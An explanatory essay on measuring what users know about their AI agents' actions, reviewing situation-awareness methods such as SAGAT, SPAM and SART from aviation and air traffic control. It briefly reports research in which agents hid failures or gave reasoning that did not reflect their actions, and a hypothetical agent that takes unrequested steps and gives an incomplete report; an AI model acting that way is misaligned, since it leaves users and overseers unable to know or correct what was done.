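# Measuring What Users Know About Their AI Agent's Activity

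## What there is to know about an agent's work

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, editing files, running code or buying things, with little step-by-step direction from a person. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, also called its user when that is one person. Agents now work for minutes or days at a time in people's mailboxes, file stores and payment accounts. A user who comes back after a run may know most of what happened or very little, and researchers have begun to measure how much. Their ideas come largely from aviation and industrial control, where psychologists have studied since at least the early 1980s what people still know about a process after a machine takes it over.

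### Agents and their traces

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots. Other software gives the model tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or running a command. The model writes out which tool to use and what inputs to give it, and the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as new input. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final message to the user. A simple errand may take a handful of cycles, and a long programming job may take many hundreds.

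Definitions of an agent vary somewhat. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, defines an agent as a system that perceives inputs, reasons over them with some autonomy and acts toward goals the user has specified. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test to select 30 products to document. A product qualified only if it could work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps of its own, change things in its surroundings rather than merely converse, and handle loosely worded requests. A dishwasher also runs unattended, but its owner knows what the cycle does. A loosely worded request leaves most of the steps to the agent, so the user cannot know from the instruction alone what the agent did.

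Users depend on the trace to learn what an agent did. The trace is the record of steps, reasoning, screenshots and summaries that an agent system shows. Staufer and colleagues documented agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten gave detailed traces of actions together with the model's written reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. For many of the products sold to businesses, public information did not make clear whether a customer could monitor an individual run. The researchers worked from documentation and demonstrations and did not test the products, so some may show more than their makers describe.

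A longer trace does not always leave the user better informed. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which more execution detail made an agent's behaviour harder to understand. This is partly because the information a user needs to judge one decision is spread over messages, tool results and intermediate files (Sun, Yan and colleagues, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, 2026). The trace can also be wrong, so a user who reads every line can still be misinformed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents hid failures when reporting results, or wrote out reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions.

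### Moving a trip by a day

Suppose a user has a flight and a hotel booked for a client visit on Tuesday. She tells her agent to move the trip to Wednesday and tidy the related email, then goes into a meeting. Over the next six minutes, the agent rebooks the flight, cancels the hotel and incurs a fee, emails the client to propose the new day, deletes a batch of messages about the old arrangements, and opens a bank statement to see which card paid for the room. It then reports that the trip is now on Wednesday and her inbox is tidy. This report is accurate, but it omits the fee, the email to the client, the deleted messages, and the bank statement, all of which she might later want to know about.

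Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call what she lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley defined it as having three levels. A person perceives the elements of the surroundings "within a volume of time and space", understands what they mean, and predicts their status in the near future. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review, describes this three-level model as the dominant framework in fields from aviation to health care.

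To test perception, one could ask the user whether the agent canceled the hotel, which one line of a good trace settles. To test comprehension, one could ask whether the cancellation fee is refundable. The trace may not contain the answer, so the user has to consider the cancellation together with the hotel's terms. To test projection, one could ask what the agent will do if the client declines the new day. It might propose another date, move the flight back, or do nothing because its task has ended. A user can answer the first question correctly and have no idea about the other two, so a test that covers only perception will overestimate what she knows.

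Sun and colleagues apply the same division to people who oversee long-running agents. In one of their examples, an agent analysing data drops the incomplete records. Its user may perceive this without understanding that the remaining records describe a different population, which changes what the results mean.

Endsley's definition does not quite fit in one respect, because a pilot's situation is mostly the present state of the aircraft, while much of what an agent's user needs to know has already happened. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their category of limited visibility, which covers users who cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do next.

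### Knowing what it did and knowing what it could do

The trip involves two kinds of knowledge. Activity knowledge is what the user knows about the agent's past and present actions, for example that it opened a bank statement. Capability knowledge is what she knows about the actions the agent can take and the data it can access, whether or not it has used them, for example that it could open every statement in the folder or pay from the account. She can have either without the other. From reading the trace carefully, she would learn that the agent opened the one statement, but nothing about whether it could make payments. If she had set the agent's permissions herself last month, she might know exactly what it could do and still not know that it had deleted anything.

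Wang and colleagues' classification of real incidents does not keep this distinction. At one point they had a separate category for incidents in which users could not tell what an agent could access or do on their behalf. They later merged it into "boundary violation", which also covers incidents in which the agent did more than the user had asked, because in both the agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated. Merging them is reasonable for classifying failures, but a test of knowledge needs to separate them, because a user can be wrong about what an agent can access or do before it has done anything.

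Product design may make capability knowledge especially hard to acquire. Staufer and colleagues observe that a single chat window can now cover everything from answering a question to acting on websites, so users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the conversation. This is an inference from the products, since the index did not measure what users expected.

Both kinds of knowledge differ from trust, approval and satisfaction, which are easier to record. The user in the example might trust the agent because it has never let her down, click "yes" when it asks about the hotel, and be pleased that the trip has moved, all while believing that she still has a room. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated prompts stop attending closely to what they approve. They also cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations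 with the chatbot Claude. Users rated some of these conversations favourably even as their beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality. These were chats rather than delegated tasks, but they show that a good rating does not prove that the user understood.

### Out of the loop

The worry that automation leaves people uninformed is much older than language models. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. When automation removes people from direct control of a process, they are slower to notice when it goes wrong and less able to take over. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four consequences: operators miss changes they should have acted on, trust the automation too much, lose awareness of the system's state, and lose manual skills.

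Automation reduces people's awareness of a task because they no longer learn about it by doing it. Someone who flies by hand learns the state of the aircraft from how it responds to the controls. When an autopilot is flying, the pilot has to get the same knowledge by watching, which people do badly. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. This hid the failure from the pilot until the compensation ended, and the aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

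In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why the missing knowledge is slow to rebuild. An experienced plant operator, she wrote, keeps in mind the results of predictions and decisions about the process, not the raw readings. Building up that picture takes time, so operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking manual control. Bainbridge was sceptical of the obvious remedies. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not help much, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Where a computer decides faster and on more dimensions than a person can, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

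The difficulty remains as automation improves, and may grow. Endsley, in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), called this the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators' awareness falls and they are less likely to be able to take over when needed. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a 2026 paper on supervisory tasks, adds that passive supervisors become worse at predicting what the system will decide, which is a failure of projection in Endsley's terms.

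This may not fully carry over to someone who delegates a trip to an agent. A pilot is in the cockpit, but the agent's user may be in a meeting, and some agents don't need her to start them. Staufer and colleagues found six products whose agents, once deployed, could respond to events such as a new email with nobody involved during the run. Pilots also have years of training on a machine with a fixed set of functions, and they can learn an autopilot's list of modes. No such list exists for a request like "tidy the related email". Wang and colleagues note that the older research as a whole studied trained operators of fixed-function automation, not ordinary people delegating open-ended tasks in everyday language. Speed is a further difference of degree, since agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

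The absent user never had awareness, so "losing" it is not quite the right description. She is closer to Bainbridge's operator arriving for a shift, but without the half hour set aside to catch up. A pilot in a stall has only seconds, but she may have a day before the flight to look up the hotel. For questions like that, knowing where to look could be nearly as good as knowing the answer, but it doesn't help with the message to the client, which the agent has already sent.

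Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make the old problem worse by giving one person two jobs at once. The user who wants the trip moved must also oversee the agent, which means granting permissions, checking that it chose correctly, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing what might follow. Doing this properly at a decision point requires keeping in mind the agent's goals, current state, earlier actions and plan, with the relevant details scattered over several places. They contend that this overloads working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, and that current interfaces are not designed to help. If a prompt about cancelling the hotel reaches the user in her meeting, she needs to recall that the flight has moved, that the client has not yet replied and what the hotel charges in order to give a considered answer, but she can click "yes"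 without recalling any of this. They say that "oversight degrades the overseer" because such shortcuts become the norm over time and the skills that oversight needs decline.

This position paper draws together other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. The only source it cites for its specific claim about working memory is a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which it uses elsewhere as evidence about experienced developers overseeing coding agents. Moving a trip is presumably less demanding. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This is a real difference in the task, but it does not show that people fail to adapt to it. Showing that would require repeatedly measuring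 what users know over months of use.

### Kinds of evidence

The most direct way to measure what users know is to ask them factual questions and mark the answers. Aviation researchers do this with a method called SAGAT, in which they freeze a simulator and blank its displays before asking. With agents, marking requires a verified account of what the agent did or may do. This answer key cannot rest on the agent's summary alone, because agents sometimes misreport their own work. It also matters whether people answer from memory or can look things up. In the evaluation of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following long-running agents, eight people looked up answers about recorded runs and got 93% right, against 80% with an existing tool. Such a score measures how easily people can find facts in a trace, not what they would know an hour later with the screen closed.

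Researchers can also plant an error in an agent's work and record who notices. This tests awareness where it has practical value, but it doesn't show whether users who missed the error failed to look or looked and misunderstood. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) compares programmers' oversight of correct, silently flawed and visibly failing output. It began with interviews and observations of 12 people's everyday AI use, and found that people are often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

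That finding is a reason to be cautious about surveys. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73.0% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, while 62.6% expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking. Without an answer key, nobody can tell how many of the 73.0% were right. Self-reports are more informative when the same people also take a quiz, because comparing the two shows calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy.

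Usage records show what people did, such as whether they opened a trace or how quickly they approved an action, but not what they took in, for the reason Bainbridge gave about operators and their logs. Incident reports establish that a particular gap in someone's knowledge arose outside the laboratory, and often its consequences, but they do not supply a rate. Wang and colleagues assigned 38 of their 695 incidents to limited visibility, and they caution that such counts describe what was reported, not how common the failures are in use. Reports also favour gaps that led to visible harm. The user in the example cannot report that the agent read her bank statement if she never learns of it.

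## Freezing the task and asking questions

In the late 1980s, Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), an aviation method of freezing a simulator and questioning the pilot.

Endsley described the procedure and argued for it in a paper in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), a volume of conference proceedings. Researchers do most of the work before anyone flies. "Global" means that the questions cover everything the operator needs to know, so the researcher must first find out what that is.

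### From a goal to a question

Researchers use goal-directed task analysis to identify the information people need for a task. They ask experts about their goals, break each goal into subgoals, list the decisions each subgoal requires, and write down the information each decision depends on. They then sort this information into Endsley's three levels: perception, comprehension and projection.

Endsley, Farley and colleagues (1998), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Commercial Airline Pilots*, did this for airline crews. Existing job analyses were of limited use because they mostly described how to carry out tasks on a particular aircraft and included little about how pilots used the information in front of them. The researchers interviewed two working airline pilots separately, in many sessions of one to four hours, and revised the analysis until both were satisfied. They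 then sent it to ten other pilots, six of whom returned reviews. The analysis covers what a pilot would ideally want to know, even where no instrument supplies it, but not how the pilot would find it out. It includes only facts that change during a flight, so it leaves out knowledge such as rules and procedures.

Researchers call a factual question of this kind a probe, and air traffic control shows how a goal becomes one. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (1994), by Endsley and Mark Rodgers, analyses the work of controllers who handle aircraft between airports. Endsley and Rodgers used that analysis to write questions for a later experiment, reported in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task* (1997).

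The controller's goal is to keep aircraft apart. Below 29,000 feet, the rules of the time required at least five miles between two aircraft horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so the controller has to keep judging whether any pair will come closer than that unless someone intervenes. This means perceiving each aircraft's position, altitude, speed and heading, comprehending how the aircraft stand in relation to one another, and projecting where they will be in a few minutes. The resulting probe asked controllers which pairs had lost separation, or would lose it if they stayed on their current courses, a question they could not answer by reading a number off the screen. The researchers took the correct answer from recorded radar data, counting the pairs that had come too close by the time of the freeze or did so in the next two minutes.

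### Stopping the simulator

Participants practise first, and Endsley found that three to five trial stops usually made them comfortable with the questions. She tells them to attend to the flying as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary. They should guess when unsure, because a pilot's guesses draw on the same experience as the pilot's decisions. They may skip questions, but skipped questions count as wrong.

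The stops come at random times, because when earlier experimenters tied them to particular events or fixed times, participants worked out the pattern and could prepare. Endsley's informal rule is to make no stops in the first three to five minutes of a trial, so that people can build up a picture of the situation, and to keep stops at least a minute apart. Each stop ends after a set time, even if questions remain. She reports that two-minute stops caused no difficulty and that people could still recall the situation five or six minutes into a freeze.

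There is rarely time to ask every question, so a computer draws a random selection from the full set at each stop. If a researcher who had built a new fuel gauge asked only about fuel, participants would soon learn to watch the fuel, and an apparent gain in awareness could be attention taken from something else. Similarly, if the questions covered only what mattered most at that moment, the pilot could learn from them where to look when the simulator restarts. A pilot may also think a question is unimportant because he has not noticed the aircraft that makes it important.

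The simulator saves the true value of each variable at the moment of the freeze, and researchers score answers against these values. An answer counts as right if it falls within a tolerance that suits the job, such as ten miles per hour either side of the true ground speed. When the computer has no answer to a question about meaning or the future, an experienced observer with access to all the information supplies one. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per question for each design were enough to compare designs when the same people tried all of them.

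Marking answers right or wrong can overrate someone who reports changes too often. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø dealt with this when they adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms, in a paper in the same proceedings. They wrote 105 questions, which covered the recent past, the present and the next few minutes for each of 35 plant measurements, such as the level in one vessel. At each freeze, the operators turned away from the displays and answered 12 of the questions, saying whether a measurement had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The researchers counted real changes that operators reported, real changes that they missed, and changes that they reported when nothing had happened. An operator who always answers "it changed" catches every real change but also reports a change every time nothing has happened.

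### A bank of 91 questions

*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) gives a recent example of such a bank. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) The researchers wanted to know whether brain activity, eye movements and other bodily signals could predict a person's awareness, so they needed a good measure of awareness to predict. They used a NASA task battery in which a non-pilot watches warning lights, takes over when an autopilot fails, retunes radios on request and pumps fuel between tanks.

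The researchers made the battery more complex so that people had something to understand and foresee. If both flight computers failed, for example, the autopilot would disengage, and a drop in power would stop certain pumps. They then carried out a goal-directed task analysis and wrote 91 yes-or-no questions. For the fuel system, a perception question is whether a given pump is on. A comprehension question is whether the level in a tank is rising, which depends on all the pumps connected to it. A projection question is whether the tank will pass its limit within 30 seconds if nobody touches the pumps.

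The lines between the levels are partly a matter of judgement. In this bank, a question about whether a warning light is red or green counts as perception, and a question about whether the same light is "nominal" counts as comprehension, although anyone who has learned the colour code can immediately work out either answer from the other. A question about whether a radio session will begin within 30 seconds also counts as comprehension, though it is about the future.

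Each of the 31 participants worked for 24 minutes, split into 12 stretches of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. After each stretch, the screen went blank and they answered 18 questions, six per level, for a total of 216 answers each. Scores for each level at each stop could range from zero to six, and the average was 4.87. Guessing on all six yes-or-no questions would give an average score of three. If participants guessed only when they didn't know the answer, an average of 4.87 would mean they knew about 62% of the answers.

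Some questions were easier than others, so a random draw might give one person an easy set. Smith and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting from each answer's score the share of all participants who got that question right. If 90% of people got a question right, a right answer scores 0.1 and a wrong answer scores −0.9. They also averaged each score over three neighbouring stops, because six yes-or-no answers are a noisy measure. They did not want to ask more questions at each stop, because the last ones would come so long after the freeze that they would test long-term memory.

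Their procedure departs from Endsley's advice in two ways. The first stop came earlier than her rule allows, and participants were paid for each correct answer, sometimes at double the rate, which gave them a reason to study for the questions. But they also lost money for every second that something in the task was out of range, so they could not neglect the task entirely.

### Evidence that the scores mean something

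SAGAT has been in use for decades but is still not a settled standard. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) note in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that better situation awareness is a common requirement for systems under test, yet testers have no single agreed way to measure it.

One reason to trust a measure is that it responds when the display changes. Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues (2000), in *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control*, tested a small window that listed the altitude, heading or speed that each manoeuvring aircraft was changing to. Ten controllers worked through three simulated scenarios with the window and three without it, with four freezes in each. The window greatly improved their knowledge of which aircraft were following the advice they had given. With 17 kinds of question and only ten controllers, one apparent improvement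 could be luck, but this is the improvement one would expect from what the window showed.

A measure of awareness should also be related to how well people perform. Endsley reports that SAGAT scores predicted pilots' results in simulated air combat. Collier and Follesø ranked six people by competence before testing them, and their scores followed the predicted order fairly closely. Salmon and colleagues' *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* is more telling because it compares freeze probes, post-trial self-ratings, and interviews. Only the freeze-probe scores correlated with performance on a planning task. The three methods did not correlate reliably with one another, so they were apparently measuring different things.

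The most common worry has been that stopping people disturbs the work being studied. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew a total of 90 simulated missions. Before a third of the missions, she told the pilots that she would record only their performance. Before the rest, she told them that she might stop the simulation, and she did so in half of those missions, for two minutes. The number of kills was almost the same in all three conditions. The pilots were shot down slightly more often when they expected a stop that didn't happen, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). They told her afterwards that they had not prepared for the questions.

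This is reassuring only about large effects. The study had only six pilots, and its statistical test treated the 90 missions as independent, although each pilot flew 15 of them. Kills and losses also do not show whether a stop changes what a pilot pays attention to afterwards, which would matter more for a test of awareness. In the 2000 display study, where each freeze lasted about five minutes, the controllers said that SAGAT might intrude on their work. The awareness measures in that study disagreed so much that Endsley and colleagues drew no conclusion about which was valid.

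### Six dials

*Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma, Cabrall and colleagues, 2018) lists six problems with freeze probes. One is that a probe can only detect what a person remembers and can put into an answer. A skilled operator may know where and when to look but remember little of what she sees.

In their experiment, 86 people watched six dials for about ten minutes and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and they wrote down the state of the dials. The researchers used an eye tracker to calculate how often each person had glanced at a dial while its pointer was crossing the threshold.

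Freeze-probe scores were low and correlated only weakly with how many crossings people caught. The gaze score correlated much more strongly with performance, at 0.78 across individuals, so differences in looking accounted for about 61% of the variation between people. For single threshold crossings, the correlation was only 0.31. De Winter and colleagues concluded that tracking eye movements is a more effective way to measure situation awareness than freeze probes, and that it doesn't interrupt anyone.

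Endsley's papers largely answer this criticism. Her procedure calls for stops at random times, but these came every 90 seconds. It also calls for questions about things that an analysis of the operator's goals has shown to matter. Someone watching for threshold crossings can forget the position of a pointer that is safely below the line without doing the job any worse, so we would expect low recall from a competent person in this task. Fighter pilots and controllers have more reason to remember what they saw a minute ago because they have to combine it with what they see now.

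The high correlation for gaze is also partly due to the task. A person can hardly notice a pointer crossing the line without looking at the dial, so looking is almost part of the performance it predicts. The dials had no combined meaning, and the participants had no plans to make. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about comprehension or projection, where two people can look at the same thing and reach different conclusions.

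The objection about memory still holds. When people can normally look back at the display, a test with the display blanked will understate how well they can do the job. But tracking their gaze cannot yet replace asking them questions. Smith and colleagues combined six kinds of sensor, including eye tracking, and could predict roughly 40% of the variation in participants' total freeze-probe scores.

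### A machine teammate in Minecraft

Researchers have since extended SAGAT from pilots to people who work alongside an AI system. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used it to test whether explanations from a machine teammate raise a person's awareness of what the machine is doing. Each participant worked with a software-controlled character to build a house in the game Minecraft. The character gathered materials and made parts, but only the person could build.

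In the first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes each. They had no explanation of the machine's behaviour in one episode, a short phrase giving its current decision in another, and a decision tree in the third. The tree was a diagram of the if-then tests that determined the machine's actions, with the active branch highlighted. In all three episodes, they could see the game from both the machine's and the person's viewpoints. Every two minutes the researchers stopped the episode and asked multiple-choice questions, three for each level of awareness.

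The perception questions were about what the person and the machine were doing at that moment. Explanations made no significant difference to these, presumably because people could already see the answers in the two views of the game. The comprehension questions covered the machine's current capabilities and the facts it used to choose an action. Both kinds of explanation helped with these, the tree more clearly (p < 0.001) than the phrase (p < 0.05). For the projection questions, people had to predict the machine's next action or say what it would do in different circumstances. Only the tree helped with these (p < 0.05).

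The comprehension result is slightly weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because the tree displays the facts that the machine considers, and a participant could answer by remembering the diagram without thinking about it. The projection result is better evidence, because participants had to use the tree to work out what the machine would do in changed circumstances. The participants were also spectators, and they could have learned to expect a stop every two minutes.

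Paleja and colleagues regarded SAGAT as highly intrusive and left it out of their second experiment, in which 30 people actually built the house with the machine. The 13 slower players, whom they called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not speed them up. The 17 faster players took longer when they had explanations. Participants overall still rated the machine as more intelligent with the tree than with no explanation. Nobody took both the awareness test and the building task, so the two experiments cannot show whether the people who understood the machine best also built fastest. They do show that a display that raises awareness in spectators can slow down people doing the task.

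Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern across the levels in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*. They had 30 people share a cluttered room with a four-legged robot. The robot went ahead to find the next place that needed attention, often out of sight behind stacked boxes, while the person worked on a word-search puzzle. Some participants wore glasses that overlaid the robot's position and path on the room, and the others saw the same information on a phone. The glasses improved perception of the robot, but did not improve comprehension, projection or awareness of the surroundings.

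The two results are consistent if people learn mainly what a display makes easy to see. Qu and colleagues compared two ways of showing where the robot was and where it was going, while the Minecraft tree showed how the machine chose. If so, a bare list of an AI agent's actions might help users say what it did without helping them predict what it will do next. Neither experiment tested this with such an agent.

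### When the user was not watching

The pilots, the dial-watchers and the Minecraft spectators all had the task in front of them when it stopped. The 1997 air traffic experiment is a useful first example outside the cockpit because its participants watched without controlling anything. Endsley and Rodgers showed 20 experienced controllers re-creations of real incidents in which a controller had let two aircraft get too close. They froze each replay two minutes before the error and again when it happened. The controllers then marked every aircraft they knew of on a map of the sector that showed no aircraft, and answered questions about each one.

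| What the controllers had to report | What counted as correct | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft present | Marked on the map | 67.1% |
| Altitude* | Within 300 feet | 59.7% |
| Heading* | Within 15 degrees | 48.4% |
| Speed* | Within 10 knots | 28.0% |
| Pairs that had lost or would lose separation | Named the pairs in the record | 86.2% |
| Aircraft that had not finished carrying out an instruction | Named the aircraft in the record | 23.2% |

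*Of the aircraft that the controller had marked on the map.

The controllers did not retain many of the details, but they still knew which aircraft were at risk of coming too close together. Their score on separation held steady when there were more aircraft to follow, while most of their other scores fell. The separation score is somewhat generous because the researchers did not count pairs that a controller wrongly named as a problem. Controllers scored lowest on instructions that a pilot had received but not yet completed. Endsley and Rodgers suggest that they were busy with other traffic and did not go back to check. A user who gives an agent a task and turns to other work is in a similar position, but lacks the controllers' training and the ten minutes they had just spent watching.

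SAGAT samples a mental picture that the operator has been keeping up to date. The user from the earlier example, who asked her agent to move a trip to Wednesday and then went into a meeting, has no such picture. A researcher who stopped her at a random moment in that meeting would learn only what she could guess from her request. She would probably say, correctly, that the flight had moved, without having learned anything about the run. Endsley encourages pilots to guess because their guesses reflect what they know of flying, but here a good guess would hide that the user had seen nothing. Her score would also be the same whether the agent's trace was excellent or useless, since she had not opened it.

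The sensible time to question a user is after she comes back and reads the agent's report, but the test then measures what she took from the report. Endsley's evidence that memory holds up covers only five or six minutes with the displays off, and a user may need to remember her agent's actions for days.

A wrong answer from this user is also harder to interpret. In a commentary in the Garland and Endsley proceedings, Charles Billings discusses Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness, which would match the real situation perfectly; attainable awareness, the best anyone could have from the available information; and actual awareness. Suppose the user does not know that cancelling the hotel incurred a fee. If the trace listed the fee, her actual awareness fell short of what was attainable, and better presentation or more careful reading might have helped. If the trace did not mention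 it, reading more carefully would not have helped. Scoring her against a complete record of the run gives zero in both cases, so a researcher also has to keep a copy of what she could see.

Pausing an agent is easy because the software can hold it between actions. The client's mailbox and the hotel's booking system keep changing, however, so freezing the whole task requires a simulated world. Questions can also distort the measurement more than they would in a cockpit, because a user who is asked "Did the agent delete any messages?" learns that it might have and can go and look. Endsley guards against such hints by drawing questions at random from a bank that covers the whole job. This is feasible for a power station, which has a fixed list of measurements, but a request to tidy the email related to a trip has no such list, and a new errand may need a new bank. One person also won't run the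 same errand often enough to give 30 answers to each question, so researchers would have to stage it for many people.

Copying the method exactly would also leave out questions about what the agent can access. The analysis of airline pilots excluded static knowledge, on the reasonable assumption that trained pilots already know what their aircraft can do. An agent's access is also largely static, since its permissions may stay the same for months. Questions based strictly on the pilot analysis would, for example, cover the bank statement the agent opened but omit its ability to make payments from the account.

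## Asking with the display on, and asking for self-ratings

A user can open the trace to check whether her agent cancelled the hotel, so she doesn't have to remember. SAGAT prevents this by blanking the displays. The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which keeps the displays on and the task running while people answer questions. Its main score is how quickly they answer. Other researchers skip factual questions and ask people to rate their own awareness, which takes less work and needs no answer key.

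### A call on the landline

Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried SPAM on 12 air traffic control instructors with an average of almost 19 years in the field. Each directed simulated traffic for 30 minutes at a time. Now and then a telephone rang at the controller's position. The controller picked it up when ready, and an experimenter read out a question and started a timer. For example, the experimenter asked which of two named aircraft was lower, or whether two aircraft would get in each other's way. Controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and about four more to answer.

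Researchers who use SPAM treat the time to pick up the phone as a sign of workload, because a busy controller lets it ring. The time to answer should then indicate awareness, because a controller who has picked up has made time for the question. Someone who already knows the answer gives it at once, someone who knows where it is on the display needs a glance, and anyone else has to search. Accuracy matters less than in SAGAT because most people answer correctly when they can look at the display.

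In practice, the delays are harder to separate. According to *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)*, a guide for people who evaluate air traffic systems, the speed of an answer also depends on workload and spare capacity. The time to pick up may also reflect more than workload. Controllers who picked up more slowly had caught more of the errors that the researchers planted in an earlier scenario. Durso and colleagues suggest that these controllers were concentrating on the current traffic and reluctant to look away.

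The delays would be even harder to interpret if the person being asked were an agent's user. She might ignore a notification for 40 minutes because she is busy with a meeting rather than with the agent. She could also read the trace before accepting the question, and would then appear better informed than she was when the notification arrived.

The 1999 study also compared SPAM with SAGAT as predictors of performance, and neither was clearly better. SPAM answers about the present, combined with a workload rating, accounted for 53% of the variation in an expert's assessment of the controller, while SAGAT answers about the future accounted for 14%. The other performance measure was the number of control actions remaining when the scenario ended, where fewer meant more efficient work. SAGAT answers combined with a workload rating accounted for 74% of the variation in this number, while SPAM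 response times accounted for 13%. The study had 12 people and used a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.15), so a repeat could give quite different percentages.

Controllers who answered more SAGAT questions about the present correctly left more work undone. The four who did well only on questions about the present left an average of 24 actions undone, compared with eight for the two who did well only on questions about the future. These groups are tiny, but the difference is a reason to report scores on the two kinds of question separately.

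### SAGAT against SPAM

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) compared SAGAT, her own method, with the competing method across many studies.

She defined sensitivity as the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference that researchers had expected, such as one between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5% across 152 studies, and SPAM's was 64%. SAGAT's sensitivity was 94% in the 64 studies that used it as she intends. Those studies froze the task during the trial, had enough participants and analysed the results by level or by question. The 94% is comparable with SPAM's 64% only if the SPAM studies were selected in a similar way.

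Endsley also objects that people can put off a SPAM question until a quiet moment, so researchers may fail to measure their awareness when they are busiest. Six of 15 SPAM studies reported worse performance or higher workload because of the questions, while none of 11 SAGAT studies did. A SPAM question adds work to a task that is still going on, which may explain why SPAM disrupted the task in more studies than SAGAT, even though SAGAT stops the task.

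In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised this review, which had appeared online ahead of print. They focused on its claim that awareness scores predict performance. Endsley had given a paper full marks if at least one correlation between awareness and performance was statistically significant, no matter how many others were not. She then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

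This rule favours papers that test many correlations. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that in a study with 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test would be significant 41% of the time, but at least one of three would be significant 79% of the time. The mean of all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers was 0.29, while the filtered mean was 0.46. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in performance that goes with awareness, about 8% instead of 21%. Even 0.29 may be too high, because the papers mentioned another 139 correlations without giving their size.

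Awareness still seems to be related to performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive association. But the relationship varies widely. Bakdash and colleagues expect individual correlations to range from −0.19 to 0.66, so people who know more may perform slightly worse in some tasks.

Bakdash and colleagues did not recalculate the sensitivity figures, but they note that Endsley scored these by the same "at least one" rule. This could favour SAGAT, which often gives a separate result for each question, while a SPAM study may give only a response time. Endsley's air traffic display study had 17 kinds of question. If a display made no difference, 17 independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about 58% of the time. Some of SAGAT's lead may therefore come from having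 more chances of a positive result, and only a reanalysis of the original studies could show how much.

Durso also has evidence for his own method, SPAM. *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?* (2006), on which he was lead author, used intelligence, memory and personality tests to predict performance in simulated air traffic control. Adding SPAM scores improved the predictions. When the researchers asked the same questions away from the live task, the answers did not improve prediction of two of the three performance measures and improved prediction of the third by only 2%.

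*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews that together cover at least 477 studies, suggests SAGAT as the current best practice, with reservations about how easy it is to use. Much of its evidence on SAGAT and SPAM comes from Endsley's reviews, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Rating one's own awareness

The most widely used self-rating method is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed around 1990 from work with pilots. In its common form, people rate ten aspects of a situation from 1 to 7 after the task. Three concern the demand on their attention: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. On the form in the Inclusive Interaction Lab's *Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, for example, a low rating for instability means the situation was "very stable and straightforward". Another four concern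 the supply of attention: how alert they were, how hard they were concentrating, how they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare. The last three concern understanding: how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation was.

*Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, another guide for evaluators, gives the formula that combines the three groups:

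Awareness = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

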